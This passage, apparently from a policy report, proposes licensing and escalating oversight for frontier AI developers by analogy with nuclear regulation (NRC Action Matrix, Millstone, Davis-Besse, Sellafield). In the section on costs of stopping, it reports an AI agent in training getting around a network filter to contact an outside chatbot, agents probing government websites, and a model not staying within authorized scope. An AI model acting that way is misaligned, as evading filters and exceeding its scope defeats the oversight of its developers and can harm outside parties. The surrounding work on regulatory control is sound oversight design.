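An inspector who meets a new company for a few weeks may favor people who talk like regulators. Suppose one applicant in ten is badly run, and the licensing body, relying on its impressions, refuses 80 percent of the badly run companies and 20 percent of the sound ones. Of 100 applicants, it would refuse 8 badly run companies and 18 sound ones, so more than two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes, and it would still license 2 badly run companies. Staged licensing reduces the harm from both errors, because a sound company loses some months instead of its business and a badly run one starts within limits.

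Those months still cost money, because a company that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays $480,000 a day whether or not it is allowed to train. A newcomer has less income than an established rival to cover this. ONR also charges applicants for its licensing work. At an assumed $1,500 a day, 6,000 days of work like that on Hinkley Point C would cost $9 million, which Safe Superintelligence could easily afford but a university spin-off could not. High entry costs would also strengthen the companies already in the market. A licensing body could reduce these costs by charging small applicants less and giving clear advice during the preparation stage.

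A licensing body may give famous founders too much credit. Ilya Sutskever's reputation as a researcher is good evidence that his company, Safe Superintelligence, can build a powerful model, but weak evidence that someone there will answer an alert at night. Founders also leave. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence about a year after it began, and Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, lost two co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026. The licensing body can check, as in airline licensing, whether managers complied with safety rules in earlier jobs. A good record is a reason to spend more time examining other parts of the company, but the company should still have to demonstrate its capability.

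Established developers might escape this scrutiny if the law gave a full license to every company already in business. ONR may require little or no shadow working when an existing licensee extends its site, because it knows from years of oversight how that company works. An AI licensing body would start without that knowledge of any developer, including older ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The law could instead let existing companies keep their current models in service for a year while they go through the same demonstrations as newcomers, and bar them from training anything more capable until they pass. Even if assessing each of the five frontier developers took only a third of the inspectors' time that Hinkley Point C did, the work would come to 10,000 days, or about 45 inspectors for a year. A new authority would probably have fewer inspectors, so it would have to examine the companies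 in turn, starting with the one whose models could do the most harm.

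## What a regulator does when culture weakens after the license is granted

A developer's safety culture can weaken after it gets a license. Its best safety managers may leave, or a rival may pull ahead and make delay seem unacceptable. A regulator that could only send a letter or revoke the license would probably keep sending letters, because revocation also hurts customers and staff who did nothing wrong. It needs intermediate steps, and a way to relax oversight when the company improves. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, grades sites by how much regulatory attention they need. Its American counterpart, the NRC, publishes more explicit rules for increasing and reducing oversight of a plant.

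### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the agency judges plants on inspection findings and on performance indicators that companies report every quarter. Both cover seven "cornerstones", which include preventing the events that start accidents, emergency preparedness and security. Each result gets a color for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The colors place the plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix.

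| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | How the plant gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green, or white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspection | Already at the lowest level |
| 2 | White results | Inspects the company's analysis of the causes | Passes that inspection |
| 3 | One yellow result | Inspects more deeply; may request an independent culture assessment | Passes the deeper inspection |
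| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Carries out procedure 95003; expects an outside culture assessment; may issue orders | Passes the inspection and fulfills a written list of commitments |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely | Orders a shutdown | Satisfies the NRC that it can restart |

A single red finding moves a plant directly from Column 1 to Column 4. In Column 3, the NRC may request a culture assessment if its inspectors find that weak culture contributed significantly to the problem and that the company has not recognized this.

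Leaving Column 4 takes longest. The NRC records the company's commitments in a confirmatory action letter, and the plant stays in the column until inspectors have checked them, even if no findings remain open. According to the manual, real improvement usually takes more than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves, the NRC may keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

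Companies work hard to stay out of Column 4. ScottMadden's *Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013), a consultancy's account of its work for the utility PSEG, estimates that preparing for a 95003 inspection costs $100–200 million. ScottMadden sells help with such preparation, so it has a reason to quote a high figure. The firm had also run a communications campaign at the plant before a Column 3 inspection, and NRC inspectors then praised the energy of the focus groups. That energy may have reflected a better culture, a well-prepared workforce, or both.

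The NRC issues fines through its ordinary enforcement process, which is separate from its color ratings for risk. That process handles violations that are willful, obstruct the regulator or cause actual harm, because a risk rating does not capture what is wrong with them. A manager who lies to an inspector commits a serious violation even if the lie is about a trivial valve.

The NRC loosened parts of this system in 2026. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Commission's decision that several white results should no longer add up to Column 3, and that white findings a company identifies itself should not count toward a column, though inspectors still follow them up. The second change gives companies a reason to look for their own faults, which an AI licensing body should want too. It also gives them a reason to claim credit for faults that an inspector was about to find.

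### How findings about culture add up

When a finding has a cause that could affect several cornerstones, the inspector tags it with one of three cross-cutting areas: human performance, finding and resolving problems, or a safety-conscious work environment, where employees feel free to raise concerns. Twice a year, the NRC counts the tags from the previous 12 months. At least 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in finding and resolving problems, count as a "theme".

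For the work environment, one finding in 18 months is enough if it affected more than one person. A chilling effect letter, in which the NRC warns a company that its employees may be afraid to speak up, is also enough. The low threshold makes sense because punishing one employee may silence many others.

Until this year, inspectors also tagged a narrower cause, such as poor control of work. In the older system that Morrow and colleagues described, four findings with the same narrow cause made a theme. Now those four would only count toward a threshold of 20. Plants may also become less likely to reach 20. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that recent and proposed changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, which the agency justifies by the industry's improved performance. If findings fell in proportion to hours, a plant that used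 to have 20 would have about 12. The Commission has asked its staff to reconsider the thresholds and ensure inspectors can still detect decline early.

A theme that persists for three consecutive assessments becomes a "cross-cutting issue". If the next assessment finds it again, the NRC may ask the company to have its culture assessed, and after that senior officials may ask to meet the board. If the findings begin in January, the theme first appears in the assessment for that calendar year, the issue opens a year later, and the request can follow six months after that. The NRC would therefore wait about two and a half years before requesting a culture assessment, and longer if the theme concerns the work environment, where it allows more time for improvement.

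None of this moves a plant to a higher column. The NRC generally has to request a culture assessment rather than require one, because it chose to issue a policy statement on safety culture instead of a binding rule. An NRC review team recommended letting inspectors evaluate culture at Column 2 plants when circumstances warrant it. According to the NRC (2026), the revised Column 2 procedure includes guidance on following up a culture issue.

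### Inside a 95003 inspection

The most intensive inspection follows the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022). Inspectors first decide whether the plant can safely keep running while they work, unless this is already clear from recent inspections. Most of the team comes from other regions or headquarters, so that the inspectors who may have missed the decline are not the only ones judging it. The NRC budgets 3,000 hours for each inspection, including about three weeks on site.

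The team checks whether the company understands why it failed and looks for the same causes elsewhere in the plant. It examines equipment, procedures and staff performance in the areas that declined. It also asks whether the budget process takes proper account of safety, whether managers' performance goals fit the promised repairs, and whether employees who disagree with a technical decision get an answer.

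The inspectors start their review of culture with the assessment the company bought from outsiders. They check that it covered contractors and corporate executives as well as plant staff, that the samples were large enough, and that the conclusions follow from the data. If the work was sound, they concentrate on what the company did about the results. If it was weak, they fill the gaps with their own interviews, focus groups and observations, or carry out a full assessment themselves.

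According to the procedure, some cultural changes may take several years, and training sessions and new managers are not enough by themselves. The inspection team also compares its findings with the plant's earlier ratings to see whether the NRC noticed the decline in time. The report on this comparison is not public, which protects frank criticism but keeps outsiders from learning how often the system fails.

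### Millstone, 1996 to 1999

Millstone, where Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors, is the clearest case of a regulator stopping a plant over how it treated its staff. From 1991 on, the company's own reviews repeatedly found that managers failed to fix known problems and tended to punish people who raised them. Over a decade, the NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year. It inspected, cited violations and escalated its enforcement, but the company still handled employees' concerns badly.

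In June 1996 the NRC put Millstone in its most serious category for operating licensees with problems. Plants in that category needed the Commission's authorization to restart (NRC, 1997). An order in August required outside checks of the plants' design and repairs. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), dated October 24, also required the company to adopt a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent overseer approved by the NRC, before any reactor restarted.

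The overseer had free access to the site. At least once a quarter, it reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation. If an employee brought the overseer a concern and refused to take it to either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC and protect the employee's identity.

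The Commission authorized Unit 3 to restart on June 15, 1998, and it restarted in July, more than 20 months after the October order. Little Harbor Consultants stayed on as overseer. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) recommended ending the oversight requirement. Allegations to the NRC had dropped substantially, which could have meant that people were afraid to complain, but employee surveys, NRC visits about every three weeks and Little Harbor's observations also supported the recommendation.

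Recovery was still incomplete in the summer of 1997, when the overseer was already at work and the NRC was considering enforcement over possible retaliation. The company wanted to keep hiring Little Harbor voluntarily, although Little Harbor's contract barred further work for 12 months after the order ended. The clause was meant to keep the consultants from writing favorable reports in the hope of future business. NRC staff did not object to changing it because they thought Little Harbor had been properly critical. A stricter regulator would have kept the clause and asked the company to hire someone else.

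Unit 2 restarted in 1999, and Unit 1 never ran again. The order's most useful feature for other licensing bodies is that it separated permission to restart from the end of oversight, so the company could sell electricity again before proving that its culture had fully recovered.

### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

The culture problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio came to light in March 2002, when workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. FirstEnergy, the owner, had missed or explained away signs of the leak for years, and its own investigators blamed managers who put production ahead of safety.

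In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant for inspection by the end of the year. The agency had the legal power and a technical reason to issue the order, but it let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency made that decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The NRC placed it under a special panel that decided what had to happen before restart, including work on management and culture. *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, an article by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, says FirstEnergy committed to an independent evaluation by consultants as a condition of restart. When the NRC approved the restart in March 2004, it also ordered yearly outside assessments for five years that covered safety culture, among other subjects.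 In 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then.

In response to the case, the NRC changed its oversight process. It told the inspectors stationed at each plant to look at every problem the company logged, so that they would notice repeated failures. In June 2006 it revised its assessment manual to take more account of safety culture. That revision introduced the culture assessments that the NRC may now request in Column 3 and expects in Column 4.

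### What a stop costs an AI developer

Both plants lost years of sales, but the electricity they sold after restarting was the same as before. An AI developer that stopped for two years would return with an obsolete product. Released models are another difficulty because they may stay in use and customers may depend on them.

The stops that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves in 2026 offer a rough measure of the cost.

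| Company | What stopped or slipped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of that kind | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
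| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, autumn | The start of its next model's training | At least six weeks |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had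 shelved the release because GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. InfoCom reported Anthropic's six-week delay.

These stops did not visibly drive customers away. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on September 29 that it was near $70 billion. Even if the second figure is too high, a collapse in sales would have been hard to miss. Customers kept paying for existing models, so any loss would come later, when the next model arrived late.

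Pausing a run that uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would also waste about $67 million over two weeks, or less if the company gave the chips other work. That is below ScottMadden's estimate of the cost of preparing one nuclear plant for a 95003 inspection.

Lost time matters more. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a paused company made no progress, a rival would pull ahead by about 8 percent in two weeks and 27 percent in six. Over the 20 months between Millstone's October order and the restart of Unit 3, the rival's AI would come to handle tasks 32 times as long as the paused company's. These figures overstate the gap, since a paused company can still do research. A developer could evidently survive a stop of weeks, but one as long as Millstone's could end its business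 at the frontier.

The 2026 stops were also voluntary. The companies chose the timing and scope, and could restart without anyone's permission. A regulator's stop would cost more if officials were slow to lift it or if investors took it as a sign of worse to come.

### Steps an AI licensing body could credibly take

A threat works only if the company believes the regulator would carry it out. Few officials would revoke the license of a company whose models run in hospitals and government offices, and Davis-Besse gives reason to doubt that they would act just because the law allowed it. The credible actions are narrower ones that stop the dangerous activity or the next model and leave existing products in service if those are safe.

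The thresholds below are illustrative. They use events that an inspector can date, because AI has no agreed equivalent of the NRC's color ratings. They also use shorter periods than the NRC's two and a half years.

| Step | Trigger | What the licensing body does | How the developer gets back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | One late report or similar minor breach | Requires an explanation and a correction | Corrects it |
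| Added inspection | Two breaches with the same cause in six months, or several missed planted faults | Samples decisions, alerts and interviews | Passes a second sample |
| Required assessment | Retaliation, or a cultural cause that the company missed | Approves outside assessors, who report to it and the company together | Fixes the listed weaknesses |
| New conditions | Weaknesses remain after six months | Adds an overseer, a staffing minimum or limits on internal use | Complies for six months |
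| Hold | The developer breaks its stopping rule, or staff cannot halt a model | Bars training or release of a more capable model | Passes named demonstrations |
| Partial suspension | The developer cannot control one activity | Stops that activity, such as tool use by its agents | Shows that the new controls work |
| Revocation | The developer cannot or will not control its hazards | Closes covered work in stages | Applies again |

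As in the Action Matrix, a serious failure should move a company directly to the step that matches its severity, skipping the milder ones. If an agent escapes from a test, the licensing body's first response should be stronger than a letter.

The hold is likely to be the most useful step, since it takes away the thing a frontier developer wants most, its next model, while its revenue continues. The company can save a copy of an unfinished model and resume training from it, so a hold costs time but need not destroy work. It does little about a model already in service, for which the licensing body needs partial suspension. A license condition could make that practical:

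> Illustration 10. Within 24 hours of a direction from the licensing body, the licensee shall be able to remove a covered model's access to tools, restrict the model to named staff, or return its customers to an earlier model. The licensee shall practice each of these at least once a year.

Officials are more likely to order a step that the company has rehearsed, and the company can no longer claim that the step can't be done safely. The condition comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded, because the licensing body could then only block the next release and require the developer to keep helping users of the old one.

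Fines would have to be set as a percentage of revenue to matter, because fines on the nuclear scale would be too small. With revenue of $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in the amount of the Davis-Besse fine in about 70 minutes. Fines suit deception or retaliation better than understaffing, where the money would be better spent on hiring.

The Millstone overseer, Little Harbor, is easier to copy and would suit a company whose staff have stopped raising concerns. Little Harbor had more independence than Apollo Research has under its contract with OpenAI, which restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff. An overseer at an AI company should send its reports to the regulator unedited and accept a ban on later work for the company, which the licensing body should enforce.

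The rules should also protect companies. A voluntary pause should not by itself move a company up a step, because the next company would then keep training and say nothing. Each week of a hold is costly, so the licensing body should decide whether to lift it within ten working days of receiving the evidence for doing so. If it misses the deadline, the hold should stay in place, but a senior official should have to explain the delay in writing and set a new deadline.

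## Sellafield as a test of oversight through a license

Escalating enforcement loses much of its force if the company knows that the regulator can never take the last step. Sellafield, a nuclear licensee on the coast of northwest England, is in that position. It holds around 85 percent of Britain's nuclear waste, according to City AM's *Sellafield*, and no regulator could make it safe by closing it.

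### Why the site cannot close

Sellafield's oldest buildings date from the 1950s, when the site made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The site later generated electricity, until 2003, and extracted reusable material from spent reactor fuel. Sellafield Ltd now stores fuel and waste there, treats the waste, and demolishes old buildings. Its owner is the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body that the energy department sponsors. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) reports spending of £2.7 billion at the site in 2023–24 and a forecast clean-up cost of £136 billion. The Authority expects to demolish the last building in 2125.

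Shutting down a power station makes it less dangerous, but much of Sellafield's hazard is waste in crumbling buildings, which would remain if work stopped. Staff have to cool, ventilate and monitor the waste until they can move it somewhere better, so an order to stop work could make the site more dangerous. The site also takes used fuel from EDF's gas-cooled reactors, which need somewhere to send it. The regulator, ONR, has the formal power to revoke the licence, but Sellafield Ltd would remain legally responsible until the danger had passed. A replacement operator would need most of the same workers.

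The riskiest buildings are two ponds and two silos that past operators filled without planning how to empty them. Sellafield Ltd is now removing waste from all four for the first time. In 2024–25 it filled 18 boxes with waste from one of the silos, meeting its target for the year. The other silo, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, has leaked radioactive water since 2018 and may leak into the 2050s, according to The Independent. The Authority says the leak is contained and poses no risk to the public.

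### How ONR sets attention levels

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses three levels of regulatory attention: routine, enhanced and significantly enhanced. According to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025), ONR sets a site's level based on overall performance over the past 12 months, the operational issues the site is dealing with, or both. A well-run site with a difficult job could therefore stay above the routine level. ONR can set different levels for safety and security, and for different parts of a large site.

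ONR sets the level by judgment, without fixed thresholds like those of the American Action Matrix, and the level carries no penalty of its own. It also does not measure hours of inspection. Hinkley Point C is at the routine level, yet ONR oversees its construction much more closely than it oversees operating power stations.

EDF's Hartlepool power station shows how ONR increases its attention to a site. ONR first put the station under enhanced attention for safety because of injuries, other incidents and problems producing safety cases. EDF agreed an improvement plan, but incidents kept increasing, and ONR moved the station to significantly enhanced attention on March 24, 2026. *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025* (Pashby, 2026) found that EDF had rated 35 of the 36 incidents as having no safety significance. ONR was responding mostly to a pattern of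 harm and near misses among workers, and still judged the reactors safe to run.

A site moves down when ONR is satisfied that improvements will last. At Dounreay, a former research site in Scotland, ONR was concerned that reorganization was affecting safety culture, among other things. The site's managers accept that they must deal with the causes of the listed issues as well as close them.

### Sellafield's ratings

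In 2019 the Chief Nuclear Inspector reported good progress at Sellafield but said that the cleanup would need "many decades of sustained national focus", according to NucNet's *Regulator welcomes progress but says many decades of sustained national focus remain* (2019). The ratings have gone both up and down since late 2023.

| Date | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | ONR says cybersecurity is under significantly enhanced attention |
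| March 2024 | Both old silos, one old pond and the stores of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium) at significantly enhanced; most of the rest at enhanced | |
| November 2024 | | Physical security returns to routine |
| March 2025 | Analytical Services, the site's laboratories, now at significantly enhanced; other areas unchanged | |
| October 2025 | | ONR expects cybersecurity to drop to enhanced by the end of March 2026 |
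| April 2026 | Laboratories on track for routine in 2027; learning from incidents still at enhanced | |
| October 2026 | Annual report criticizes industrial safety at Sellafield | Annual report finds cybersecurity across the industry still below the expected level |

The April 2026 entries come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR Site Report* (2026), which covers the previous six months at Sellafield. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) describes ONR's latest annual report, published on October 8. The Chief Nuclear Inspector judged the industry safe and secure overall, but had less confidence where companies had not firmly established improvements in leadership, governance and specialist skills.

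The silos' rating is hard to interpret because old waste in a leaking building would justify close attention however well Sellafield Ltd was run. The laboratories are a better test of management because their rating changed within a few years. Baker reports in *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns* that the company had wasted £127 million on a laboratory refurbishment. The company has since repaired the existing laboratories' roof and ventilation and replaced their main electrical board.

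### Auditors, members of Parliament and a whistleblower

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in October 2024 that Sellafield had made progress but was not yet achieving value for money. The company needed to improve its workforce's capability and deal with deteriorating equipment and buildings, and it lacked a comprehensive measure of how far it had reduced risk. Without that measure, it is harder to tell whether regulation is working, because counting the boxes of waste moved does not measure the danger that remains.

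The audit also revealed that Sellafield's board had abandoned planned staff cuts in 2023 because of safety fears (Dunton, 2024, *NAO*). The company had agreed in its 2021 settlement with the Treasury to reduce its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 over a decade. Licence Condition 36 would have required it to assess cuts like these before making them, so the license may have influenced the board without any order from ONR.

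Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in June 2025 that poor performance, substandard equipment and staff shortages were making "intolerable risks" worse, according to The Irish Times. The company had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from several buildings. Nine major projects were a combined 165 months late in 2018, and four of them have since been delayed by another 58 to 129 months each, according to the committee chair's annual report, reposted in Salisbury CND's *Sellafield* (2025).

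The committee also called the culture "sub-optimal". Its evidence included 16 non-disclosure agreements that Sellafield Ltd had signed in three years, and £377,200 that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had paid in 2023–24 to settle employment claims. Alison McDermott, a consultant who reported bullying and harassment at the site, told Byline Times (2025) that the company had turned on her and tried to buy her silence with £160,000. An employment tribunal had rejected her claims against the company.

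David Peattie, the Authority's chief executive, told members of Parliament that the group took staff concerns "incredibly seriously" and generally avoided non-disclosure agreements. He welcomed the committee's scrutiny when its report came out.

Sixteen agreements in three years at a company of more than 11,000 people is about one a year for every 2,000 staff. That rate doesn't show that bullying is common, and a settlement may have nothing to do with safety. British law voids any clause that stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But an employee who has signed an agreement may not know this, and colleagues who hear about the payment may decide to keep quiet. The committee asked the Authority to publish information on how common bullying and harassment were, and how common staff thought they were. In October 2026 the Authority published a report on its workforce with a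 chapter on measuring organizational health.

ONR has also been looking at culture. In March 2026 its inspectors met the company's head of personnel to discuss leaders' behavior, whether staff felt safe speaking up, and the company's first survey using the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory. ONR called the meeting valuable. Its site report does not include the survey results or suggest that it took enforcement action over them.

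### The cybersecurity prosecution

In December 2023 the Guardian reported that hackers linked to Russia and China had got into Sellafield's computer systems. The company and the government said they had no evidence of a successful attack by another state. ONR was already investigating the site's cybersecurity, and in 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield Ltd for offenses committed between 2019 and 2023.

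Sellafield Ltd faced three charges, all for failing to follow a security plan that ONR had approved. One was for inadequately protecting sensitive nuclear information on its network. The other two were for not arranging annual checks by an authorized tester, one for its office computers and one for the systems that control plant. The company pleaded guilty in June 2024. In October a court fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

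The conviction established the facts in public, and ONR expected the site's chief executive and information security chief to keep improving its performance. But the fine was about an eight-thousandth of what the Authority spent at the site that year. It was also mostly a transfer of public money, because taxpayers fund Sellafield Ltd and the fine went to the Treasury.

### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

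Sellafield has repeatedly fallen short of the staff it must keep on site at all times to respond to an accident. The shortfalls it reported in 2024–25 contributed to a 36 percent rise in nuclear safety reports across the industry. ONR classed the shortfalls as minor, partly because the company counts one missing person as a shortfall even when others could do the job. But in October 2025 ONR sent an enforcement letter about their cumulative effect. Sellafield Ltd replied in March that it could still carry out its emergency plan, and acknowledged the danger of coming to treat shortfalls as normal. It set up a group of senior managers to deal with them.

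ONR is also pursuing a broader staffing issue because Sellafield Ltd has not adequately shown that it has enough people to maintain nuclear safety. The company is revising its staffing baseline, and ONR has agreed to later dates for parts of that work. The company is also running a voluntary exit scheme and changing its structure, so inspectors held a workshop in March to ask how it would control the combined effect of these changes.

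Planning for the old silos had a similar weakness. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent a year examining whether Sellafield Ltd could keep emptying them. An ONR inspection record, *Sellafield Site* (2026), rates training, qualifications and operating instructions green, which means no formal action. Because plans for the future workforce were not mature enough, it rates organizational capability amber, which means the company must improve. A companion inspection rated organizational capability green, so the weakness did not extend to all the work on the silos.

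The most revealing inspection, described in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield* (2026), examined how Sellafield Ltd learns from near misses. In December 2025 a specialist from the regulator sampled four events that could have been serious. The company had investigated two of them, only one with a method suited to finding root causes, and neither investigation led to changes across the company. The instructions for sorting incident reports were unworkable, so staff routinely did not follow them. The inspector rated the company amber on all three legal duties but found no material increase in risk, and praised the staff who sort the reports. The regulator sent an enforcement letter in January.

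However, ONR attributes part of the rise in reports to Sellafield's greater willingness to admit breaches of its own procedures, a change that a better safety culture would produce.

Serious near misses continued. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes an emergency evacuation in September, after a compressor supplying breathing air to a protective suit failed and its backup failed too. ONR's report for April to September 2026 also lists heavy lead blocks that fell about six meters and a damaged container of special nuclear material. It is hard to infer much about culture from a handful of events at a site this large, but a company would need to investigate an event like the breathing-air failure well.

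### What the license achieved

Many things changed at Sellafield while ONR was watching it closely. ONR's licence powers account for only some of them.

| Change | ONR's part | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Waste now leaving all four old ponds and silos | Assessed the work and released hold points under the licence | The owner's strategy and public money |
| Physical security back to routine | Held the higher rating until the site had finished upgrades and passed a demanding exercise | The company's own security program |
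| Fire safety at the old ponds rated green | Formal enforcement under fire law, then a follow-up inspection | The company's repairs |
| Laboratories on track for routine | Raised their attention level | The company's repairs; auditors and members of Parliament had criticized it |
| Plan to cut 2,500 jobs dropped | Condition 36 applied to such cuts | The board's decision |
| Non-disclosure agreements and settlements made public | Little visible part | The Public Accounts Committee, after whistleblowers and the Guardian raised the culture |

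The license's clearest contribution is its hold points. ONR has told Sellafield Ltd that it needs permission before it installs safety-significant equipment in a new plant for treating plutonium, so ONR can ask for changes while they are still cheap. But hold points only control work that the company wants to do. They can't make it retrieve waste faster, and withholding consent for long would add to the delay.

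The most drastic change in how Sellafield is run was a change of ownership. A private consortium, Nuclear Management Partners, managed Sellafield Ltd until the government lost confidence in the arrangement. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority ended the contract and took over the company in April 2016. The workers and the licensee stayed, so the site kept running while its management changed. ONR could not have changed the ownership itself, although a licensee under new ownership still has to satisfy ONR.

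The energy department became ONR's government sponsor on August 1, 2026, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The same department sponsors the Authority that owns Sellafield. ONR still makes its own regulatory decisions, but one minister is now accountable for both the regulator and the cost of what it requires.

### Pressure without a threat of closure

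Defenders of this system could say that years of enhanced attention show that a license keeps pressure on a troubled operator. If so, attention ratings should fall when the company improves, faults should stay fixed after ONR intervenes, and ONR should act more forcefully when it finds the same fault again.

A skeptic would say that Sellafield Ltd can outlast pressure from any regulator because nobody will close it. If that is right, we would expect inspectors to keep finding the same faults, deadlines to slip without consequences, ONR to rely on letters, and the big improvements to come from whoever controls its funding.

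The record supports the defenders on faults that had a physical remedy or a clear test. Regulatory oversight of physical security returned to the routine level after the site passed an exercise it could have failed. The old ponds passed a fire inspection, and the laboratories have new electrical equipment.

The record supports the skeptic on maintenance and staffing. ONR rated maintenance in the special nuclear materials area amber four times between January 2023 and January 2026, but did not send an enforcement letter covering the whole trend until February 2026. It has also extended staffing deadlines. In the six months to March 2026, it sent Sellafield Ltd four enforcement letters and, according to its own list, no enforcement notices. ONR can direct the company to halt an operation or a reorganization, but an inspector might reasonably hesitate to halt the removal of waste from a leaking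 silo.

Whether a regulator can close a site may matter less than the skeptic thinks. Aldermaston, where Britain designs and makes nuclear warheads, is about as hard to close as Sellafield, yet ONR returned it from enhanced attention to routine in March 2025. At Devonport, the dockyard that maintains the navy's nuclear submarines, ONR closed an issue about leadership and decision making that was in its most serious category. Hartlepool, a commercial power station that ONR could realistically shut down, got worse. Three sites can't settle the question, but they suggest that the threat of closure is neither necessary for an operator to improve nor enough to prevent decline.

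A shortage of capability fits the evidence at Sellafield better. The company could buy security upgrades and fire protection fairly quickly, but it could not quickly hire experienced investigators, maintenance staff and planners. ONR found that the company had too few qualified people to investigate serious near misses. More letters would not have produced these staff, and an order to hire might not have either, although it would have brought the problem to the owner and the Treasury sooner.

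The skeptic is still right about a company that has the necessary staff but prefers to use them elsewhere. ONR would then need a threat that managers take seriously, and at Sellafield it has few. It can prosecute, embarrass the company publicly, or stop particular projects, but stopping projects may hurt the public more than the managers.

### An AI developer that governments depend on

Within a few years, a government's tax office, hospitals and cyber defense might all depend on one AI developer's models. If the licensing body found that the developer had left its safety teams without staff, ministers would resist any order that might interrupt those services, and the developer would know this.

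The licensing body would have two advantages over ONR. One is that it could hold back a developer's next model while leaving the current one in service. The hold works only while the government doesn't need the next model itself. A defense ministry waiting for that model would lobby against the hold, so the licensing body should not answer to a department that is one of the developer's main customers.

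The other advantage is that another company can run a copy of a model, whereas nobody can copy Sellafield's silos into a better building. But the arrangements have to exist before the crisis:

> Illustration 11. If a public body relies on a covered model for an essential service, the licensee shall maintain a plan under which another approved company could run that model within 30 days, and shall rehearse the plan every year.

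An extra copy of the model would give thieves another target, so the government might keep it sealed in a secure data center and open it only for rehearsals. The replacement company would also know less about the model's faults, and might be able to run it but not repair it. The arrangement would keep the model running for months but would not permanently replace the developer. That could be long enough for a court or a minister to change the developer's owners or managers, as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority did at Sellafield.

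Those months would also help a company that is willing to comply but short of people. The licensing body could restrict new work while the company recruited and trained safety staff.

The licensing body should also decide beforehand what happens when it finds the same fault again. For example, a rule could require it to use a formal power, or publish its reasons for not doing so, after a third amber rating on one condition within three years. At Sellafield, such a rule would have forced a decision on maintenance before the fourth amber rating.

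It should also publish separate ratings for hazard and conduct. The developer with the most capable models would always need close oversight, so customers and ministers could not tell from a single rating whether it was well run. If the hazard stayed high while the conduct rating fell for two years, the public bodies using its models would have a reason to start moving to another supplier while they still had a choice.

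## How to judge culture without arbitrary decisions

A developer could lose its government customers because of a low conduct rating, and could go out of business if refused a license. It would want to know what officials had measured and what it could have done to get a different result. If the licensing body based its decision on a weak safety culture, it might struggle to explain either.

### The objection

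If a license condition simply required "a good safety culture", two honest inspectors could examine the same company and disagree, because most of the evidence, such as the number of incident reports, can be read in two opposite ways. A founder who attends every safety review may care about safety or may be intimidating the reviewers. A company that wanted to comply couldn't tell which reading an inspector would choose, so it wouldn't know what to change.

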